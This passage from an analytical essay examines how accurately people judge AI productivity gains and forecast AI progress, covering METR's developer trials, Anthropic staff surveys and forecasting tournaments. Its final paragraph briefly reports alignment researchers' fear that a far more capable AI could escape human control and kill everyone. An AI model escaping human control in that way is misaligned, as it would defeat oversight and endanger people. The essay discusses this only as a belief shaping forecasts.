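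*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such guesses with the time the work took. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for that task.

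The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, each taking about two hours. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and noted how long they spent on each task.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on working time | Equivalent uplift |
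|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Programmers' impression afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The 19% figure came from their own records of hours worked, so they knew how long they had spent but misjudged how that compared with working without AI. They were also good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. Like the football fans, they combined good discrimination with a strong bias, and months of experience hardly reduced the bias.

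The outside experts' forecasts suggest that hope was not the main cause of the overestimates, though programmers who enjoy using AI might want it to be faster. The economists were mostly academics with little to gain from AI's success, while some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies. The two groups were almost equally wrong, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. People can therefore badly overestimate how much AI speeds up work without having a stake in it. A more likely cause of the error is that both groups had seen the same encouraging evidence, such as AI's high test scores and earlier experiments in which it sped up programmers on simple, artificial tasks.

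The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write instructions, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it was measured on very large projects the programmers knew well. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools are also out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, compared with up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. But it also found that the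 programmers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 ÷ 0.84), and that evidence that people misjudge uplift may still hold.

### Programmers who refused to work without AI

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and in February 2026 it published results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Tasks took the original ten 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These figures correspond to uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04.

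METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without it.

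An experiment can miss much of the uplift from AI if programmers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to one hour each. This reduces the total from 100 hours to 66, an uplift of about 1.5. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the researchers see only the other seven and measure an uplift of about 1.1.

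The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in the data. AI reduced working time by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as in the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimated reduction to 20%, which is only a rough illustration because no analysis can recover the results of tasks that nobody submitted.

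METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026. This is plausible, but the refusals to work without AI show only that people expected it to help a great deal, as the programmers in the first trial had. People may also refuse because they find working without AI unpleasant. One participant compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Ubers, and another hesitated to join because "I really like using AI!" Giving up paid work is still better evidence than a questionnaire answer, because people lose income by doing it.

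Programmers also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they increasingly ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked.

### Speed and value in a survey of technical workers

With its experiment in trouble, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR worded the question.

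Estimates of how much AI increases the speed of work differ from estimates of how much it increases the value, because people take on different work when AI makes it faster. The increase in value matters more for forecasts of AI progress. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. If AI doesn't affect the rest of her work, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks to produce unaided, so she is almost four times as fast by that measure. But she would never have built the website without AI, and it may add little to her research.

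METR also asked about value at different dates. The medians were 1.3 for March 2025, looking back, 2 for March 2026, and 2.5 for March 2027, looking ahead. The first figure is close to what the programmers in the trial believed about their speed in early 2025, when they were actually working more slowly. The respondents did different jobs, so their figure could be right, but its similarity to the programmers' belief doesn't support it, because METR had found that belief to be wrong.

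Seven respondents gave the most extreme answers, saying on at least two of the value questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR examined public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It doubted two others because they described agents doing more than METR thought agents could. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

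The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though no respondent had to give up any pay.

### Whether METR's staff are better judges

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suggests four possible reasons. The staff knew about the first trial and may have corrected their estimates toward the truth, or corrected too far. Their work might also differ from other people's, or they might be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly toward the first reason.

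Self-selection may also help explain why METR's staff look cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, compared with a far higher share of METR's staff and their contacts. People enthusiastic about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. If so, self-selection raised the other groups' averages more than METR's, and the staff would look cautious even if they judged their own work as other people do.

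METR's staff also have a stake. METR is well known for showing that programmers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so an employee who reports a large gain might seem to be ignoring that finding. The same kind of social pressure can make a researcher in an enthusiastic group give an early date, but here it pushes estimates down. The finding came from 16 programmers in early 2025, and the tools are much better in 2026, so it can't be used to work out how much to subtract from 2026 estimates. A person who still assumes that AI slows her down may be as wrong as those programmers were.

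The failed claims of tenfold gains make it more likely that other respondents exaggerated than that METR's staff were too cautious. But these claims are evidence about only the most extreme respondents. METR could test its staff's answers directly by randomly choosing weeks in which they work without AI and having someone else judge the results. Until then, the staff's answers are a reason to be wary of everyone else's, but not a basis for correcting them.

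### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has asked its employees about uplift several times, and their answers have risen quickly:

| Date | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 staff | 1.5 |
| September 2025 | Six researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Median 1.25 |
| February 2026 | Fewer than 20 staff using Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2, mean about 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff using Claude Mythos Preview | Median about 4 |

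In August 2025, Anthropic found that staff used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on that model's abilities and risks. Seven researchers each spent over two hours testing the model on their own work, and six reported productivity gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had picked the seven from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Their typical estimate was still lower than the wider staff's a month earlier, perhaps because they had thought about it for longer. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the February results, with gains ranging from 30% to 700%.

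The March survey asked staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. That wording should exclude some of the unneeded websites. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4, partly because of METR's research. Its report on the model noted that AI research also depends on computing power, and estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic had also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or different.

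This caution is evidence against strategic overstatement, but Anthropic had a reason to be cautious. Its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if AI causes it, as a danger threshold. A company in that position may want to tell investors that its staff are four times as productive without suggesting to regulators that the pace of progress has doubled.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had not explained what the 4x meant. It might mean that staff would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, or that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered the second very unlikely. He guessed that the multiplier under the second definition was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research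 engineering alone, and thought that well-informed Anthropic staff would give a number closer to 1.5 than 4.

He also disputed Anthropic's view that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported, which would be about 40. Greenblatt assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs, and that faster staff speed up only the first part:

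speed of AI progress = ⅔ × uplift^0.55 + ⅓

An uplift of 4 gives about 1.75, and an uplift of 5.3 is enough to reach 2. The exponent, 0.55, is below 1 because faster staff still share the same computers for their experiments.

### An estimate from lines of code

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports altogether. Kwa (2026) started from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI did nothing for the other half of their work. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is then

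output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This factor hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a figure Kwa took from METR's first trial, the factor falls to roughly 2. Kwa's overall estimate was about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed with it.

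Kwa's method doesn't depend on how fast people feel, but it assumes that they divide their time sensibly. If they write extra code because it's fun to do with AI, that code counts as progress. The method may also work less well as AI writes more. The same formula implies an uplift of at least 6.7 when applied to the increase of more than 45 times that Anthropic gave for the third quarter.

Lifland and colleagues estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for October 2026, which implies an uplift of about 3.7 under Greenblatt's formula. The staff's figure of 4 may therefore have been too high in March but roughly right half a year later. But Greenblatt thought exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 were somewhat plausible, and these give uplifts from about 2.8 to 11.

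### Why a constant exaggeration might not matter

The AI Futures Project argues that the surveys can be useful even if staff exaggerate. It measures the gain from using AI as uplift minus one. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the true gains at the two dates, and let *k* be the factor by which staff exaggerate them. The first line below shows the reported growth if *k* stays the same, and the second shows it if *k* changes from *k*₁ to *k*₂:

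(*k* × *g*₂) ÷ (*k* × *g*₁) = *g*₂ ÷ *g*₁

(*k*₂ × *g*₂) ÷ (*k*₁ × *g*₁) = (*k*₂ ÷ *k*₁) × (*g*₂ ÷ *g*₁)

In the first line the exaggeration cancels out, so staff who always double their gains still report the right growth rate. In the second line, any growth in the exaggeration looks like growth in the gain. Suppose that the figure of 1.25 was correct in September 2025. The true growth rate then depends on the true uplift in spring 2026:

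| True uplift in spring 2026 | Growth of the true gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as staff reported | 12 times | 2.0 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.5 months |
| 1.75, Greenblatt's guess for research engineering | 3 times | 4.4 months |

The AI Futures Project adjusts the two-month doubling time to about 3.5 months, because Mythos Preview was better than the long-run trend in Anthropic's models would have predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower, and put current uplift at 2 instead of 4.

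The starting figure is also unreliable because it is the median of six answers. If the calculation starts instead from the 1.5 that 132 staff reported in August 2025, the gain grew sixfold in seven months, doubling every 2.7 months. METR's survey suggests slower growth. Its respondents' gain in value rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every seven months. They answered the same question about both dates at the same time, so a change in respondents or wording can't explain the rise, but they had to remember how useful AI had been a year earlier.

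The cancellation also works only if people multiply their gains by a constant factor. In METR's trial they didn't, because the true gain was −0.16 and the programmers reported 0.25, and no positive factor turns a negative gain into a positive one. They may instead have multiplied the whole uplift, or added a fixed amount to it. Either would make the true gain in September 2025 much smaller than 0.25, and proportional growth from such a small value is very fast. If the staff had added 0.2 to their uplift both times, the true gain would have grown from 0.05 to 2.8, or 56 times. A constant bias of this kind would make the reported growth rate too low, even though every reported uplift was too high.

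The exaggeration may have grown. As AI improves, people give it more work they would never have done by hand, which widens the gap between speed and value. Staff who hear every month that AI is transforming their company may also come to expect larger gains, and the trial suggests that expectations influence what people think they experienced. But Anthropic's staff had become more used to AI by 2026, and some had read METR's results, which may have made them more careful.

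The direct way to find out would be to measure real and reported uplift in the same people at two times. METR knows of only one study that has measured both even once for the same people and the same measure, its own trial with 16 programmers in early 2025. A second measurement would require people to do some of their work without AI, which fewer are willing to do as they come to rely on it.

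## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

Reports of uplift are hard to check. The organisers of forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by choosing questions that will have clear answers, collecting everyone's forecasts at about the same time and scoring them once the answers are known. They also recruit people with no particular attachment to AI, many of them superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and world affairs. If enthusiasm is the main source of error in AI forecasts, superforecasters should do better than people who work on AI.

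### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

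By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to four results that AI achieved. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The fourth is the gold-medal performance that AI systems reached in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students.

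| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts thought these results were two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but neither group gave any of them more than a 50% chance. The four errors are correlated because better language models raised all the scores, so anyone who underestimated language models was likely to be wrong on all four.

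Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

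The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Self-selection of optimists into a field could explain the experts' greater optimism in each case. A reader in 2022 who knew only that the experts were more optimistic could not have told which of their forecasts to trust.

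Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

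The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust, but people's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

### Earlier contests with the same result

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and repeated the exercise for 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, results were in "the far right tail" of what people had predicted. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast for reputation points, were closest to the outcomes. Those of superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, were furthest off. The superforecasters' predictions were still too low in the second year, whereas those of machine-learning researchers had improved.

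*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranks the groups differently, reporting that experts underpredicted progress more than forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different experts, but in both, the forecasts of both groups were too low.

In the tournament described in *takeaways from the metaculus ai progress tournament*, Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. General pessimism about AI would have made all three forecasts too low.

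### A survey of people who expected AI soon

The AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, recruited a very different group through its newsletter and social media. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed the forecasts with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

About 73% of the respondents said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A cautious reader would discount these forecasts, because the respondents' worries, and often their careers, centred on AI arriving soon.

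| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
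| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(Two benchmarks have a second starting figure because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record while the survey was open.)

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one, and too low on the other two. A few enthusiasts predicted RE-Bench scores above the maximum that the survey's notes implied was possible. People who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores, because a model that wins cybersecurity contests sounds dangerous.

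Respondents expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. Their forecasts were low partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date. It included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. The 80% confidence ranges that some respondents gave contained the true figure only 58% of the time.

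The median respondent predicted about three times as much public concern about AI as there was. People who think AI could end in disaster presumably want the public to notice, so desirability bias could explain the error. Another possible explanation is that respondents spend much of their time with people who talk mostly about AI. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number.

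Fear didn't consistently raise respondents' forecasts of danger. The survey included questions about OpenAI's own ratings of the risks from its models. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give useful help to people without expertise. Respondents' forecasts were more accurate for cybersecurity and model autonomy, where they gave 60% and 65% chances to increases that also happened.

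Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores but was about as accurate overall. Its average accuracy score was −0.014 and the second group's was 0.059, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 39% of the time. One year's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of which group's timelines are better, partly because people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about how much they matter. Some forecasters, for example, expect models to pass every test and still take decades to replace workers.

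### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It asks them new questions roughly every month.

The first surveys showed a wide gap between the panel and the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei had said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things, and in May that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. On average, experts expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. (The institute first presented this as a 23% probability. It changed the wording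 after readers pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability.)

The panel's forecasts differed little by profession. Researchers compared computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, two groups at a time. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce 5%. So working in the industry doesn't seem to have made people much more optimistic. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, which is too few to show whether having a large personal stake makes people more optimistic.

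AI progress passed several of the panel's forecasts within months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader replied that this was less dramatic than it looked, because the test had only 15 hard problems at the time, of which earlier models had together solved three and the new one solved five. Even so, the model reached the level forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

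The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of April and May 2026. Panelists forecast the highest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured a model's time horizon at 3.1 hours.

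Those medians imply a doubling about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave almost the same historical doubling time, 210 days, for horizons at 50% success, but estimated about 135 days for 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew that fast too, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. The panelists may have based their forecasts on the old trend after a faster one had replaced it.

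The experts and superforecasters had nonetheless become more impressed by AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely moved.

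By then, superforecasters were no longer more sceptical than experts on every question. They expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, both far later than the heads of AI companies expected.

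Later surveys have covered risks and benefits instead of timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

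The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers June and July 2026. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 to 95 by 2100. That is a gain of about 0.2 years per year, which matches the rate at the turn of the century and is a fifth of the rate required for longevity escape velocity.

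### Superforecasters on their own replacement

The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. Superforecasters have an obvious stake in this question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, although people who wanted to protect their status would be expected to give the latest.

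The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a similar result from a contest with live human opponents. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to be significant, compared with about 20 points a year earlier.

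Not all skilled forecasters anticipated this progress. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing in 2025 that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and doubting that they were suited to forecasting. He now thinks the models are close to competing with the best.

### The forecasters who expected more

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised in six months typically took six to 18, a lateness ratio of 1 to 3. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI might well arrive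 by 2030. But he also counted his own forecasts as mostly too slow. In August 2025, as a member of the panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most panelists made. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's worried volunteers had predicted the 2025 score almost exactly.

The most extreme error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, for a lateness ratio of about 0.06. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Gary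 Marcus, the sceptic who made the only simply correct prediction on Jessica Taylor's list for 2025, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The most aggressive forecasters still tended to predict progress too early. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described, a lateness ratio of about 1.5. A preliminary update in July raised the pace to 75%, a ratio of about 1.3. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

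The panel's cautious forecasts were more accurate about the wider economy. Most panelists expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Amodei's unemployment forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true.

### Why early events attract high forecasts

Detached forecasters can also have reasons to shade their answers toward early dates. Someone who says a war will begin within five years may be proved right next month, but someone who says it won't has to wait the full five years. Scoring rules are designed so that people do best by stating what they believe. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) prove that this design fails when people prefer rewards sooner and the organisers score each forecast as soon as the event happens.

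Suppose the forecaster values a reward paid early at 1 + *r* times the same reward paid at the deadline. With the common scoring rule based on squared errors, her best answer is

stated probability = (*p* + *e* × *r*) ÷ (1 + *e* × *r*)

where *p* is the probability she really believes and *e* is the part of it that falls early. For example, she might believe that a technology has a 20% chance of arriving in the first half of the period and a 10% chance in the second, so *p* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.2. If she values early rewards 25% more, she should state 0.35 ÷ 1.05, or about 33%. If *r* or *e* is zero, honesty pays again. The more impatient she is, the more she should exaggerate.

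Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern on Metaculus, which awards reputation points as soon as a question is settled. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who would control the Senate after an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Their main analysis compares how each of 202 active forecasters answered the two kinds of question, adjusting for topic. For events that occurred 30% of the time, forecasters gave an average probability of 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could happen early. For events that occurred 70% of the time, they gave about 70% and 79%.

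The explanation is less certain than the pattern. Forecasters might overestimate how often dramatic events happen, and such events seldom have a fixed date. Hoga and Lehmann reply that when a question is reversed, and people forecast the chance that something will *not* happen, their answers are too low, as we would expect if forecasters were impatient. But people who overestimate change would make the same error. An experiment that randomly varied when people received their points would distinguish between the two explanations.

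Most of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and only about 3% of those on events that could come early concerned AI. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with the length of the forecast. It should be especially strong in public life, where a commentator who predicts AGI by 2027 can become famous that year, but a sceptic must wait much longer for recognition. To remedy this, they prefer to ask whether something will have happened by a fixed date and withhold all rewards until then. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament awarded its prizes in roughly this way. The incentive favours early predictions, so it can't explain why detached forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Where it operated, they probably expected even slower progress than they reported.

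### Caution or an unusually fast period

Some forecasters might predict late dates to protect their professional reputations. A superforecaster's reputation depends on sober judgment, and an academic who predicts something that sounds like science fiction risks looking gullible even if he turns out to be right. Hoga and Lehmann mention research on forecasters who move toward the crowd, despite what they privately know, to avoid having the worst prediction. Being wrong does little harm to a forecaster's reputation when all his colleagues are wrong too. If this happened, the supposedly detached forecasters also had a personal stake in what they predicted.

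The superforecasters overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, which suggests they weren't cautious in general. They may still have been concerned about respectability, since nobody looks foolish for expecting clean technology to improve. The early date they gave for their own replacement is better evidence against status as a motive, and so is their raising their opinion of AI more than the experts did. Prizes for accuracy should have reduced any deliberate distortion of the forecasts, though the football fans stayed biased when money was at stake.

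Superforecasters' errors about AI may come more from their method than from their motives. In most tournaments, people score well by assuming that things will go on much as before, and in 2022 a rule that simply predicted no change beat individual participants. Someone who became a superforecaster by trusting that assumption would carry it over to AI benchmarks, where it fails badly.

Most of the settled questions also concern an unusual few years in which AI improved faster and faster. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the quicker progress since 2024 would last, so he put many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable compromise, but progress turned out to be faster than he forecast. All the AI questions depend on the same burst of progress, so dozens of them may amount to little more than one test. A tournament on self-driving cars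 held in 2015 and scored in 2020 would have made the sceptics look like better forecasters than the engineers.

But a fast period can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021 and 2022, before the acceleration that Todd describes. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's contests also repeated the mistake after seeing the first results. The explanation that best fits the record is that forecasters expected too much continuity, and then progress accelerated. Nobody has tested the respectability motive directly by randomly assigning forecasters to answer under their own names or anonymously.

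More questions from the 2022 tournament fall due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superhuman AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (0.99 ÷ 0.91), which would be little evidence that the experts were wrong to give AGI a 9% chance.

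## Alignment researchers' own timelines

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many of them fear that an AI far more capable than people would escape human control and could kill everyone, so they would like it to arrive later. If desirability bias were the only influence on them, their timelines would be too late. But an early date also makes their work urgent, helps them raise money and puts them at the centre of events. They may have other reasons to lean one way or the other:

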